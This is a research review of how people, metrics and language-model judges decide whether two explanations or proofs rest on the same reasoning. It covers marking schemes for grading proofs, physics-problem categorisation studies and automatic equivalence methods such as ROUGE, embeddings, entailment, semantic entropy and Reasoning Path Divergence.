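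Early versions measured similarity with latent semantic analysis, which represents a text by how its words tend to occur together in a large collection of writing. The method ignores word order, so it treats "the car pushes the truck" and "the truck pushes the car" as identical. A student could therefore mention every expected idea, link them wrongly and still get credit. Checking an explanation against a list of separate points shows which considerations it contains but not how it links them.

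### Grading proofs with and without a key

Proofs are a better test of how much a reference answer helps a grader, because researchers can give the same grader the same proof with and without the reference. Proofs are also harder to grade than problems with a short final answer, since a proof may have no such answer, and a faulty argument can still reach the right answer.

For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues collected 435 proofs that language models had written for 145 competition problems. Five experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. For each problem, they had a marking scheme that a language model had derived from reference solutions. The schemes gave points for particular steps and deducted points for particular mistakes. More than one expert marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks on these were within one point of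 each other 87.5% of the time.

The researchers then had language models mark the proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows how often each model's mark was within one point of the experts' mark.

| Grader | Neither | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.5% | 65.3% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 57.0% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
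| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6% | 39.9% | 70.0% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5% | 30.3% | 68.5% | 66.4% |

Every model did much better with a marking scheme, while a reference solution alone helped o3 and GPT-5 but made little difference to the other two. A reference solution shows one way to solve the problem, but the grader still has to decide which steps matter and how much each is worth, which a marking scheme already specifies.

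Without a key, the models gave marks that were too high. On average, o3 gave 0.9 points too many, and the excess was largest for poor proofs. With both documents, o3 had almost no average bias toward high or low marks. The key also raised o3's marks for good proofs, so its effect was not just to make o3 stricter.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their system groups similar correct solutions from an online forum, finds the group closest to the proof, writes a marking scheme based on that group, and then grades the proof. They measured agreement with human marks using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. On 385 solutions to problems from two 2025 olympiads, kappa was 0.36 with no reference, 0.42 with a reference solution, and 0.67 to 0.73 with both a reference solution and a marking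 scheme.

Without a scheme, Gemini graded less accurately than a grader who gave every solution the same mark would have. Many of these solutions had earned the same mark, so giving that mark every time would have been within one point on 56% of them. Gemini was within one point on 32% with no reference and 29% with a reference solution alone.

Nearly all the improvement was on unfinished or flawed work. Even without a reference, Gemini could usually tell complete proofs from incomplete ones. It struggled to judge how much of an incomplete proof was done, which partly depends on convention because someone has to decide how much credit each step gets.

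Some of the agreement may therefore come from using the same conventions as the experts. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 a different marking scheme from the one the experts had used. Its agreement with them fell, even when the same language model had written both schemes from the same instructions. The experts hadn't followed their scheme strictly, but it had still influenced their marks. Two graders who share a marking scheme will agree more than two who use different but equally good schemes, and the extra agreement is not evidence that either understands the proof better.

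These graders were all 2025 models, and newer ones may depend less on an answer key. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also tested an automatic grader that was given a reference solution and guidelines. The paper called the grader a reasonable proxy but relied on human experts for its main results.

### Whether a step is there and whether it is any good

A study of legal reasoning asked scorers to judge both things about the same texts. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave the model GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had it reason towards a decision. The court's own approach has four steps:

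1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression?
2. Did the interference have a basis in law?
3. Did it pursue a legitimate aim?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society?

Three senior law students compared 60 of the model's responses with the court's published reasoning. For each step, they recorded whether it was present and rated from 1 to 5 how fully the model had carried it out. Three language-model judges did the same.

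The three students disagreed in only 11 of 240 cases about whether a step was present. Pairs of students agreed 97% of the time, but the kappa was just 0.14. Raina and colleagues attribute the low kappa to nearly every step being present, which makes high agreement likely by chance. They are right, but having so few missing steps also means that the study hardly tested whether people can spot one. The published averages imply that only 13 of the students' 720 judgments were "missing". At least 11 of those came from the disputed cases, so there was no case in which all three students said a step was missing.

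The language-model judges' result has the same problem. They matched the students on 96% to 98% of these decisions, but a judge that always answered "present" would have matched about 98% of the students' individual judgments.

The students' quality ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most were 4 or 5, and alpha was only 0.09. The language-model judges agreed with one another more (alpha 0.41), but their ratings correlated weakly with the students' average, from 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but cannot replace human raters.

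The evidence supports caution about the judges, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. If the students' ratings had as little in common as an alpha of 0.09 suggests, even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.5 with the average of three students. The judges may share a bias, as the researchers suspect, or they may have noticed real differences that the students rated inconsistently. More raters, or responses with a wider range of quality, would help distinguish these possibilities. The judges and students still ranked the researchers' three prompts in the same order, so the judges may be more useful for comparing systems than for scoring single responses.

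A case about printouts sent to a prisoner in Türkiye shows how an explanation can include a step but handle it poorly. Under one prompt, GPT-5.4 discussed at length whether the interference was lawful, but concluded only that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding that it was not. The court always reaches a firm answer on this point, and a finding of unlawfulness would have decided the case, but the model moved on to the next step. On necessity, it missed the practical point that persuaded the court, that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages.

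A scorer deciding whether a step is present only has to find one passage that fits a description, and can point to that passage if another scorer disagrees. Rating the step's quality requires weighing its accuracy, depth and firmness against each other and then deciding what separates a 3 from a 4. Scorers who read the text the same way can still disagree about the weighting and the cutoff, just as annotators with different personal standards disagree when they judge paraphrases.

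A good marking scheme avoids part of this problem by replacing one judgment of quality with several judgments about whether the response contains specific points. Graders might check whether a response considers the burden on prison staff instead of rating how well it assesses necessity. According to Raina and colleagues, a study of Greek bar exam answers found that language-model judges agreed with experts only when they had rubrics tied to specific passages that experts had marked. However, someone has to foresee which considerations matter. A response that defended the prison's decision on some other sound ground would get no credit for the item on staff burden.

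### Valid alternatives marked wrong

Even a very simple scoring key can deny credit to a valid explanation. Suppose a teacher marks proofs that 91 is not prime and gives one point for writing 91 as 7 × 13 and another for noting that neither factor is 1 or 91. A student who uses the difference of squares can earn both points. A student who uses Fermat's little theorem, and shows that 2⁹⁰ leaves the wrong remainder when divided by 91, earns neither, although the proof is complete. The teacher could reword the key to accept any valid proof that 91 is not prime, but then scorers would have to judge validity for themselves, which the key was meant to avoid.

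Researchers who grade proofs try to reduce this risk. Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat the marking scheme as a detailed guide to the expected solution and to credit other valid methods. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, human graders judged whether each argument was sound, not whether it resembled the reference, and gave full credit for new methods. One set of instructions for automatic graders in *QED-Nano* (2026) puts mathematical validity first and makes matching the reference solution sufficient for credit but not required.

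An answer key can also list several methods. One of Ma and colleagues' marking schemes gives the same two points for proving a lemma about polynomials with either Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs. Mahdavi and colleagues collect many solutions, group them, and compare each proof with the most similar group. Both approaches help only with methods that someone has already found.

It is unclear how well graders follow instructions to be flexible. Ma and colleagues compared a flexible prompt, which told the grader to credit equivalent steps, with a strict one, which told it to penalise any departure from the marking scheme. The strict prompt made o3 less accurate. The share of its marks within one point of the experts' fell from 76.5% to 72.8%, and its marks went from about right on average to 0.3 points too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been too generous, so the strict prompt made it more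 accurate, raising its share from 62.7% to 67.4%. Strictness may prevent more mistakes than it causes when the grader is weaker.

That comparison does not show how often a correct alternative loses marks. An average fall of 0.3 points could be a small loss on most proofs or a loss of three points on one proof in ten. Overall agreement does not distinguish these cases either, since a grader could fail every unusual proof and still have high overall agreement if such proofs are rare. To measure these losses directly, researchers would need proofs that experts had confirmed as correct without using a key. They could group these proofs by whether they follow the reference solution and compare the marks each group receives with and without the key.

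Some correct solutions that differ from the reference are probably more likely than others to be marked wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues instruct their grader to treat any contradiction with the reference solution as an error. A correct proof can appear to contradict the reference without actually doing so. For example, a proof by contradiction might begin "suppose 91 is prime", which a careless grader could mark as a false statement.

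Unfinished alternative solutions are even harder to grade. A grader can check a complete proof step by step without knowing any other solution, but giving fair partial credit requires knowing how much work remains. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that being able to solve the problem by a different method is not enough to judge this. If nobody has completed a proof using the student's approach, the grader has nothing to measure the student's progress against.

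A scorer who looks for resemblance to a key can be too lenient on unsound reasoning that looks right, as well as too harsh on sound reasoning that looks unfamiliar. Ma and colleagues found that their best automatic grader sometimes gave high marks to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme but rested on false claims.

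## Experiments on what sways people's comparisons

Raters who agree can all be making the same mistake. To find shared errors, researchers have to change one feature of the material, such as its wording or its supposed author, and see whether people's answers change. Psychologists have run relevant experiments on physics problems, people's own arguments and the meanings of common words. None of these experiments had people judge whether two explanations express the same reasoning, so the results are only indirect evidence about such judgments.

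### Sorting physics problems by appearance or by principle

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to group 24 textbook problems by how similar their solutions would be. Participants could not use pencil and paper.

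The undergraduates mostly grouped problems about similar objects. All eight put two problems about rotating disks together, and seven did the same with two problems about blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students mostly grouped problems by the law of physics they would use. Six of the eight put together two problems that look unrelated but can both be solved with conservation of energy.

When the undergraduates sorted the problems again, they made nearly the same groups, so they weren't sorting at random. In an agreement study, they would have had a perfect score on the two disk problems. But sorting by object is not always a mistake, because problems about the same objects often use the same law.

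Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems in which problems with the same objects could involve different physical laws. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. One novice labelled a group "conservation of energy" because its two problems mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A physics professor's sorting differed from the researchers' answer key on only one problem, and a PhD student's differed on four. These results come from individuals, so they illustrate the contrast but can't show how common it is.

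In a separate task, eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge how difficult each problem was. The two groups chose many of the same words. What seems to set experts apart is what they infer from those words, for example that no outside force is acting. If so, telling raters to read more carefully won't help much when they lack the relevant knowledge.

### What larger classes showed

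Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, gave a similar task to 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven physics faculty. They found much more variation within each group. The faculty did much better than the graduate students, but many introductory students sorted as well as many graduate students, so having a physics degree doesn't reliably mean that someone will sort like an expert.

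*Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (2016), a shorter paper by the same researchers, compares their students with those in the 1981 study. The table shows the percentage of people who used each category. The algebra-based class sorted a set that included seven of the original problems, and its figures in the table are for those seven. The calculus-based class sorted a set with none of them.

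| Category | 1981 novices (8) | 1981 PhD students (8) | Algebra-based class (109) | Calculus-based class (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 50% | Not listed | 19% | 18% |
| Springs | 75% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| Newton's laws | Not listed | 75% | 18% | 38% |
| Energy principles | Not listed | 75% | 31% | 73% |

Mason and Singh find it hard to explain why no novice in the 1981 study used energy principles. They suggest that the novices may have taken mechanics long before and forgotten it, but Chi and colleagues say the novices had just completed a semester of it.

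Part of the puzzle may be explained by the original tables, in which Chi and colleagues listed only categories that more than one person in a group had used. One novice could therefore have used energy principles without this appearing. If 31% of students use that category, as in the algebra-based class, the chance that at most one student in a group of eight will use it is about one in four. At the calculus-based class's rate of 73%, the chance is less than one in a thousand, but that class sorted different problems. The 1981 study is good evidence that appearance can mislead beginners, but its sample is too small to show how often.

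Some apparent mistakes also depend on the answer key. When either force or energy would solve a problem, Chi and colleagues counted as correct whichever principle gave the simplest or most elegant solution in the view of their assistant, an engineering student. Mason and Singh asked several physics faculty whether elegance was a fair test of expertise. The faculty disagreed, and many thought that any principle leading to a correct solution should count.

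### When appearance and principle conflict

Mestre, Dufresne and colleagues (1988), in *Hierarchical Problem Solving as a Means of Promoting Expertise*, came closer to a direct comparison. They showed a model problem and two others to 42 undergraduates who had earned at least a B in introductory physics, and asked which of the two "would be solved most similarly" to the model. Only one option shared the model's principle, but either could share the model's objects and terms. The table shows how often someone would choose correctly by comparing only objects and terms.

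| Wrong option looks like the model? | Right option looks like the model? | Correct choices from appearance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 50% |
| No | No | 50% |
| No | Yes | 100% |

The students answered 60% of the items correctly before any training. Someone relying only on appearance would average 50%, as would someone guessing, so the total can't show which the students were doing.

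One group of 14 then spent five one-hour sessions with a computer program that made them choose a principle before doing anything else. Their score rose from 56% to 66% overall, and by 17 percentage points on items where appearance pointed to the wrong answer. Two other groups solved the same practice problems without the program. One group's score stayed at 61%, and the other's fell from 62% to 58%. The trained group started lowest, so some of its gain may be chance, but the result suggests that people compare better if they identify the principle first.

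*The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, 1989) found that similar surface features clearly impaired even experts' judgments, though experts relied mainly on principles. *Problem Representation in Experts and Novices*, a study of arithmetic equations, found that novices tended to focus on features such as the digits when these competed with a mathematical principle, but could focus on the principle when only that varied. A test in which only the principle varies will therefore overstate how well people judge ordinary material.

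These results may not fully apply to explanations, because the participants compared problems and had to work out the principles themselves. An explanation often states its principle, which should make comparison easier. But some explanations use a principle without naming it, as C did with the difference of squares. Others name a principle that the argument doesn't use, and a rater who relies on key terms could make the same mistake as the novice who saw the word "energy".

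### Failing to recognise one's own argument

One might expect people to recognise their own reasoning most easily. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) gave online participants five short logic problems, each with an unstated premise. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote an argument for their choice.

Participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's original choice. At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked participants whether they had noticed it.

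| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Did not report noticing the switch | 47% | 54% |
| Of these, rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejection rate when their original answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejection rate when their original answer was right | 41% | 43% |

The true share who missed the switch may be higher. Of the participants who said they had noticed, only 32% in the first experiment and 40% in the second could say which problem the researchers had altered. If only those participants noticed the switch, more than 80% missed it in each experiment. That estimate is an upper limit, because some of the others may have noticed at the time and later forgotten which problem it was.

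Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises a sceptical interpretation, that people who missed the switch weren't paying attention. They had also done worse on the logic problems than those who noticed. But inattention alone wouldn't explain why they rejected their own wrong arguments much more often than their right ones. They must have been reading well enough to tell some good arguments from bad ones.

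The switch changed both the argument's supposed author and the answer participants believed they had given, so they were also reading an argument against what they took to be their own view. Trouche and colleagues note that people generally examine arguments more critically when they disagree with the conclusion. The results therefore don't show that people reject arguments merely because someone else wrote them.

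Some evidence suggests that authorship matters less than disagreement. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment in which equally strong arguments came from either highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect how people evaluated them. They expect, however, that a speaker's status affects how much effort people put into understanding an argument. A rater who expects little from an author might therefore read carelessly and miss a match.

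Failing to notice the switch is also different from judging two arguments to be different. Participants could not see their original submission, and nobody asked them to compare the two versions. Side by side, nearly everyone would have noticed that the words were identical. A closer test would show participants their original argument next to a paraphrase of it and ask whether the reasoning is the same. Experimenters would tell some participants that the paraphrase was based on their own argument and others that it came from a stranger.

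### Assuming that other people mean the same thing

Two explanations can also look alike because they use the same word, even if their writers understand it differently. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, studied how much people's understanding of common words varies. They recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each person one animal or one American politician. Participants answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. Every question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

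The researchers used a statistical model to group people whose answers followed similar patterns, treating each group as sharing a concept. The model allowed for inconsistency in each person's answers. The estimated chance that two random people share a concept ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", found similar numbers of concepts.

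Participants were poor at telling which of their answers other people shared. They typically guessed that about two thirds of people would agree with them, whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%. Their guesses rose only for answers that nearly everyone shared.

These guesses can't be compared directly with the chance of sharing a concept, because participants estimated agreement on single answers, and two people in different groups can still agree on most questions. Always guessing two thirds would also be correct on average if the average agreement rate were two thirds. The clearest finding is that people who gave an unusual answer did not realise it was unusual.

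Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words. These figures are unlikely to be simple percentages of matching answers. If a share p of people choose one of two options, two people picked at random match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. The figures are therefore a poor basis for calculating how much people overestimated agreement.

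When two explanations share a word, raters can miss that the writers used it for different considerations. Suppose two loan officers both write that an applicant's income is "unstable", one because it varies from month to month and the other because the applicant's contract ends soon. Raters who assume the word has a single meaning will wrongly agree that the officers gave the same reason. Marti and colleagues tested words on their own, and the rest of an explanation often makes the meaning clear, so it is unknown how often this happens. Researchers could measure it by asking writers what they meant by each key term, then having raters compare the explanations before and after seeing those answers.

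### What a direct experiment would vary

A direct experiment would show people two explanations and ask whether both rest on the same considerations. Researchers would write the pairs themselves, with half matching and half not, and have several experts check the answer key independently. The most important feature to vary is how much wording the explanations share. For example, each of these could follow "The applicant's debts are too high for their income":

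| | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar wording** | The applicant's debts are too large for their income. | The applicant's rent is too high for their income. |
| **Different wording** | This person owes more than someone on their pay can manage. | This person has changed jobs four times in two years. |

If wording sways raters, they will make most of their mistakes on pairs with the same reasoning but different wording, and on pairs with different reasoning but similar wording. Overall accuracy could hide this. For example, raters might say "same" for 90% of matching pairs and 60% of differing pairs when the wording is similar, but for 60% and 22% when it is different. With equal numbers of matching and differing pairs, their accuracy would be 65% for similar wording and 69% for different wording, although most errors would be false matches when the wording is similar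 and missed matches when it is different.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to tell two kinds of pair apart from a tendency to favour one answer. It measures that ability as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of matching pairs called "same", F is the share of differing pairs called "same", and z converts each share to a position on a normal curve. In this example, d′ is about 1.03 with either kind of wording. Similar wording has made raters readier to say "same" without making them any better or worse at telling the pairs apart.

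The experiment should also vary whether the explanations reach the same conclusion. Pairs that share a consideration but reach opposite conclusions are rare in ordinary data, so researchers would need to write them. For example, one loan officer might say that debts of 30% of income are manageable, and another that they are too high. Some raters should see the pairs with the conclusions removed, much as Desai and colleagues hid the models' conclusions while their judge matched the evidence. If the considerations stay the same, any change in the raters' answers must come from the conclusions.

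Testing the effect of the author is simpler, because the texts can stay the same. Researchers could tell raters, at random, that a pair came from one person, from two people, or from a person and an AI system. Since the right answer would not change, any consistent difference between these groups would be a bias. Authorship and disagreement changed together in the logic experiments, so researchers would also need to vary whether raters accept the conclusion to separate the two effects.

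An explanation can get longer by using more words for the same considerations or by adding new ones. Experiments should test these in separate conditions, because extra words mainly give raters more to read, while extra considerations also require them to decide which points are essential. In both conditions, the longer pairs should differ in the same consideration as the short pairs, so that raters always have the same change to find.

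Raters should differ in expertise, and researchers should measure that expertise with a test rather than infer it from a degree. Each rater should see all four combinations of same or different wording and same or different reasoning, since experts may be better overall but still make more mistakes when wording and reasoning conflict.

Such an experiment would need about 290 independent judgments of differing pairs in each of its two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false matches from 20% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. Those judgments should cover many pairs and many raters, because a result based on a handful of pairs could come from peculiarities of those texts.

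## Automatic judgments of equivalence

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so anyone comparing thousands of explanations will want software to do it. Four kinds of method are common. Word-overlap scores count shared words, embedding methods turn each text into a list of numbers and measure the distance between the lists, entailment classifiers check whether one text follows from the other, and language-model judges answer a written question about the pair.

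The explanations of why 91 is not prime show how these methods differ. A writes "91 is 7 times 13", B writes "it is the product of seven and thirteen", and C gets the factors from 10² − 3². Suppose a fourth writer, D, writes "91 is not 7 times 13". The table compares B, C and D with A.

| Method | B (paraphrase) | C (another method) | D (contradiction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, from 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
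| Embeddings | Probably close | Probably close | Probably close |
| Entailment in both directions | Match | Probably no match | No match |
| Language-model judge | Match | Depends on the instructions | No match |

The first row is a calculation. The others are what one would expect from how the methods work, and individual models may differ.

### Counting shared words

The score in the first row is ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual score is 2L/(m + n). A has five words and its paraphrase, B, has eight, but they share only "is", so B gets the lowest score, 2/13. C shares "91 is" with A and scores 4/16 if symbols and exponents don't count. D contradicts A but contains every word of it, so D gets the highest score,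 10/11.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes an older practice of marking a model's answer correct if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer was above 0.3. With the reference "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and fails. If the reference is that full sentence, "The capital of France is Lyon" scores 0.83 and passes. McCabe and colleagues used a language-model judge instead, partly because some models give longer answers than others without being less correct.

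Comparing short answers as exact strings causes similar problems. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives an example in which the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a model might correctly answer "the FBI" or "F.B.I." String comparison is still used where answers have a standard form. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses it for one set of mathematics problems, after tidying up the notation, but acknowledges that the rule, which treats ½ and 0.5 as different, may mislabel equivalent answers.

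Researchers have also built tests for the opposite error, which is judging two sentences equivalent because they share words even though their meanings differ. The best known is *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), which contains pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained on earlier paraphrase collections got fewer than 40% of its pairs right. Adding similar pairs to their training data raised that to 85%. Much of their weakness therefore came from the earlier training data, though training cannot fix the same weakness in a score that only counts words.

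### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers usually treat each list as a direction in space and calculate the cosine distance between two texts u and v:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Embeddings represent texts as vectors, and the distance between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way. Embeddings can capture that "seven" and "7" are related, which word counting can't. Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) found that embedding-based measures tracked human ratings of explanations better than word overlap did (*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*). But their raters judged how clear and informative each explanation was, not whether two explanations gave the same reasons.

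The main weakness of embeddings for this purpose is that they largely reflect a text's topic. All four sentences about 91 concern the same multiplication, so their embeddings will probably be close together. *Reasoning Path Divergence* measured the distance between the two solutions in each of 8,986 pairs, both long and both answering the same mathematics problem. Most distances fell between 0 and 0.04, whether or not the solutions used the same method.

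### Entailment in one direction or both

An entailment classifier, run in both directions, should match A with B and reject D, which contradicts A.

C is harder to judge. In strict logic, every true statement of arithmetic follows from every other, so A and C entail each other, and all correct proofs that 91 is not prime would count as equivalent. But classifiers learn from everyday sentences and mostly check whether one text already contains what the other says. C contains A's factors, as 10 − 3 and 10 + 3, but A contains no squares. A classifier would therefore probably judge that C entails A, but not that A entails C.

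A rule that accepts entailment in either direction would then count A and C as a match. *Drafting Event Schemas using Language Models* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2023) used a classifier with this looser rule to compare events listed by language models, such as those in a disease outbreak, with events listed by people. Three raters each checked 216 of the pairs that the classifier had matched. Only 55% of these matches were accepted by at least two raters, though 75% were accepted by at least one, and agreement between the raters (alpha) was 0.43.

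The classifier matched the generated event "Implementation of preventative measures" both to people keeping their distance and to people getting vaccinated. Gunjal and Durrett defend such matches as reasonable for checking whether a list covers a topic. They would be a serious problem for comparing reasons, because a vague explanation would match many specific ones that have little to do with each other. Requiring entailment in both directions prevents this, but it also rejects pairs in which one text only adds a detail.

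### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy is the best-known use of two-way entailment. It estimates a language model's uncertainty from how much its answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", which differ only in wording.

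The method has three steps:

1. Sample M answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, where |Cᵢ| is the number of answers in group i:

SE = −Σ (|Cᵢ|/M) log(|Cᵢ|/M).

If all ten of a model's answers mean Paris, they form one group and the entropy is 0. If the classifier wrongly puts two of them in a separate group, the entropy rises to 0.50. Tjandra and colleagues trained models to respond "I don't know the answer" to questions whose entropy was above a cut-off, and tried nine cut-offs from 0.25 to 2.25. At the lowest cut-off, this one grouping mistake would train a model to stop answering a question it had answered consistently.

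McCabe and colleagues tested how closely automatic groupings of answers match a person's. They used 131 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and had the model GPT-4o-mini answer each question 100 times. One annotator grouped the answers by meaning. The table shows how often each method agreed with the annotator on whether two answers belonged together, averaged over questions.

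| Method | Answers had several meanings | Answers all had one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, judged by a language model | 84% | 80% |
| Entailment, judged by a smaller classifier | 85% | 89% |
| Embeddings, best of five settings | 82% | 80% |
| Embeddings, worst of five settings | 66% | 60% |

The right-hand column is easier to interpret because the annotator put every answer to those questions in one group, so every disagreement is a false split. The language model separated 20% of the pairs, and the smaller classifier separated 11%. The left-hand column is not corrected for chance. If a question's answers have many different meanings, most pairs differ, so a method that separated every pair would score well.

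Embeddings with a well-chosen cut-off did almost as well as entailment, and slightly better on one of the study's other measures (0.87 against 0.84). But the cut-off is hard to choose without human labels to tune it on. The study also had only one annotator, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed on these groups.

Small errors add up when a judge has to compare several answers. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a vision model the same question five times and had a language model count how many answers meant the same as one chosen at random. The count matched the consensus of two experts exactly for 66 of 100 lists of five answers and was within one for 91. A judge that compared the chosen answer with each of the other four, and had an independent 90% chance of being right each time, would get all four comparisons right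 for about 66% of lists.

Semantic entropy measures variation in answers, not in reasons. If a model always concludes that 91 is not prime but proves it differently each time, grouping its conclusions gives an entropy of 0. Grouping its whole explanations would probably put nearly every one in its own group, because a long text almost always contains some detail that the others lack.

### Instructions for language-model judges

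A language-model judge can avoid this problem because its instructions can specify which differences matter, but its verdict then depends heavily on those instructions. The judge's instructions in *Reasoning Path Divergence* class the difference between writing (a + b)² and writing a² + 2ab + b² as superficial. C rewrites 10² − 3² as (10 − 3)(10 + 3), which is the same kind of step, so this judge could reasonably say that A and C use the same method.

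*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives its judge the broader rule, which counts two explanations as different if they differ in even one crucial step. C's crucial step does not appear in A, so this judge should label them different.

When Lee and colleagues simply asked their judge to distinguish different approaches, it often separated solutions that used the same mathematical idea because they differed in notation, formatting, or whether they checked the result at the end. They then added a list of differences to ignore, told the judge to merge doubtful cases, and had it review its groups before answering. They developed these instructions on different pairs from those later used to compare the judge with human labels, so the comparison was a fair test. Letting the judge reason for longer before answering made little difference.

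### Reasoning Path Divergence

Reasoning Path Divergence, a metric that compares two solutions step by step, is also designed to ignore superficial differences. Researchers developed it because they wanted to train models on several truly different solutions to each problem, and had to find these in a collection with up to 16 solutions per problem.

First, the language model Qwen3-14B summarises each solution in three to five steps. Its instructions ask for descriptions that are specific about the method but leave out the numbers. "Combine the individual rates to find the total work rate" is at the right level, while "Calculate 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2" is too concrete. An embedding model then turns each step into a list of numbers. For each step in the shorter solution, the metric finds the closest step in the longer one, and it averages these smallest distances:

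D = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ distance(aᵢ, bⱼ),

where a₁ to aₘ are the steps of the shorter solution and b₁ to bₙ those of the longer one.

Suppose A and C each spell out their arguments in full. The distances in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| A's steps | C1: write the number as a difference of squares | C2: factor the difference | C3: check that neither factor is trivial | C4: conclude that it is not prime | Smallest |
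|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor the number | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Check that neither factor is trivial | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Conclude that it is not prime | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The score is (0.12 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.04, which is very low. C1, the step that makes C's method different, doesn't affect the score because it isn't the closest match for any step in A. Averaging over C's steps instead would give (0.30 + 0.12 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.11.

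The researchers chose this one-sided comparison so that a more detailed version of the same solution would not count as different. As a result, the metric can miss a new idea in the longer solution. The researchers write in their appendix that a solution with a truly new step will count as distant, but this holds only if the new step is in the shorter solution. The metric also ignores the order of the steps, so two explanations that link the same considerations in different ways can have a distance of 0.

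The step-by-step distance can still separate solutions that whole-text embeddings cannot. One problem asks for the constant term of (x² + 2x + 1)(x² − 3x − 2) + (x² + 4x + 3)(x² − 2x − 1). One solution multiplies everything out, while another multiplies only the constant terms and adds the results. The whole-text distance between them was 0.015, smaller than for more than half of the pairs, but the step-by-step distance was 0.259, larger than for 87% of pairs. The researchers chose this as one of two illustrative examples, so it doesn't show how often the metric separates such solutions.

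In a broader test on 100 problems, five methods each picked the two most different solutions to every problem. Qwen3-14B then judged whether the two solutions in each pair used different strategies.

| How the pair was chosen | Judged different |
|---|---|
| At random | 27% |
| Largest distance between embeddings of the full texts | 40% |
| By a language model that read all the summaries | 44% |
| Largest distance between embeddings of the summaries | 48% |
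| Reasoning Path Divergence | 53% |

With only 100 problems, the lead of five points over summary embeddings could easily be chance. The lead over random choice could not.

### How far the judge's errors affect the 53%

The researchers checked the judge on 100 pairs that people had selected, half of them different and half the same.

| Human label | Judge said "different" | Judge said "same" |
|---|---|---|
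| Different | 41 | 9 |
| Same | 13 | 37 |

The judge was right on 78 of the 100 pairs. Because the set was balanced, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.56. The judge called 82% of the differing pairs different, but also 26% of the matching ones. It called 27% of randomly chosen pairs different, almost the same rate as for matching pairs, so nearly all the differences it found by random choice could be false alarms.

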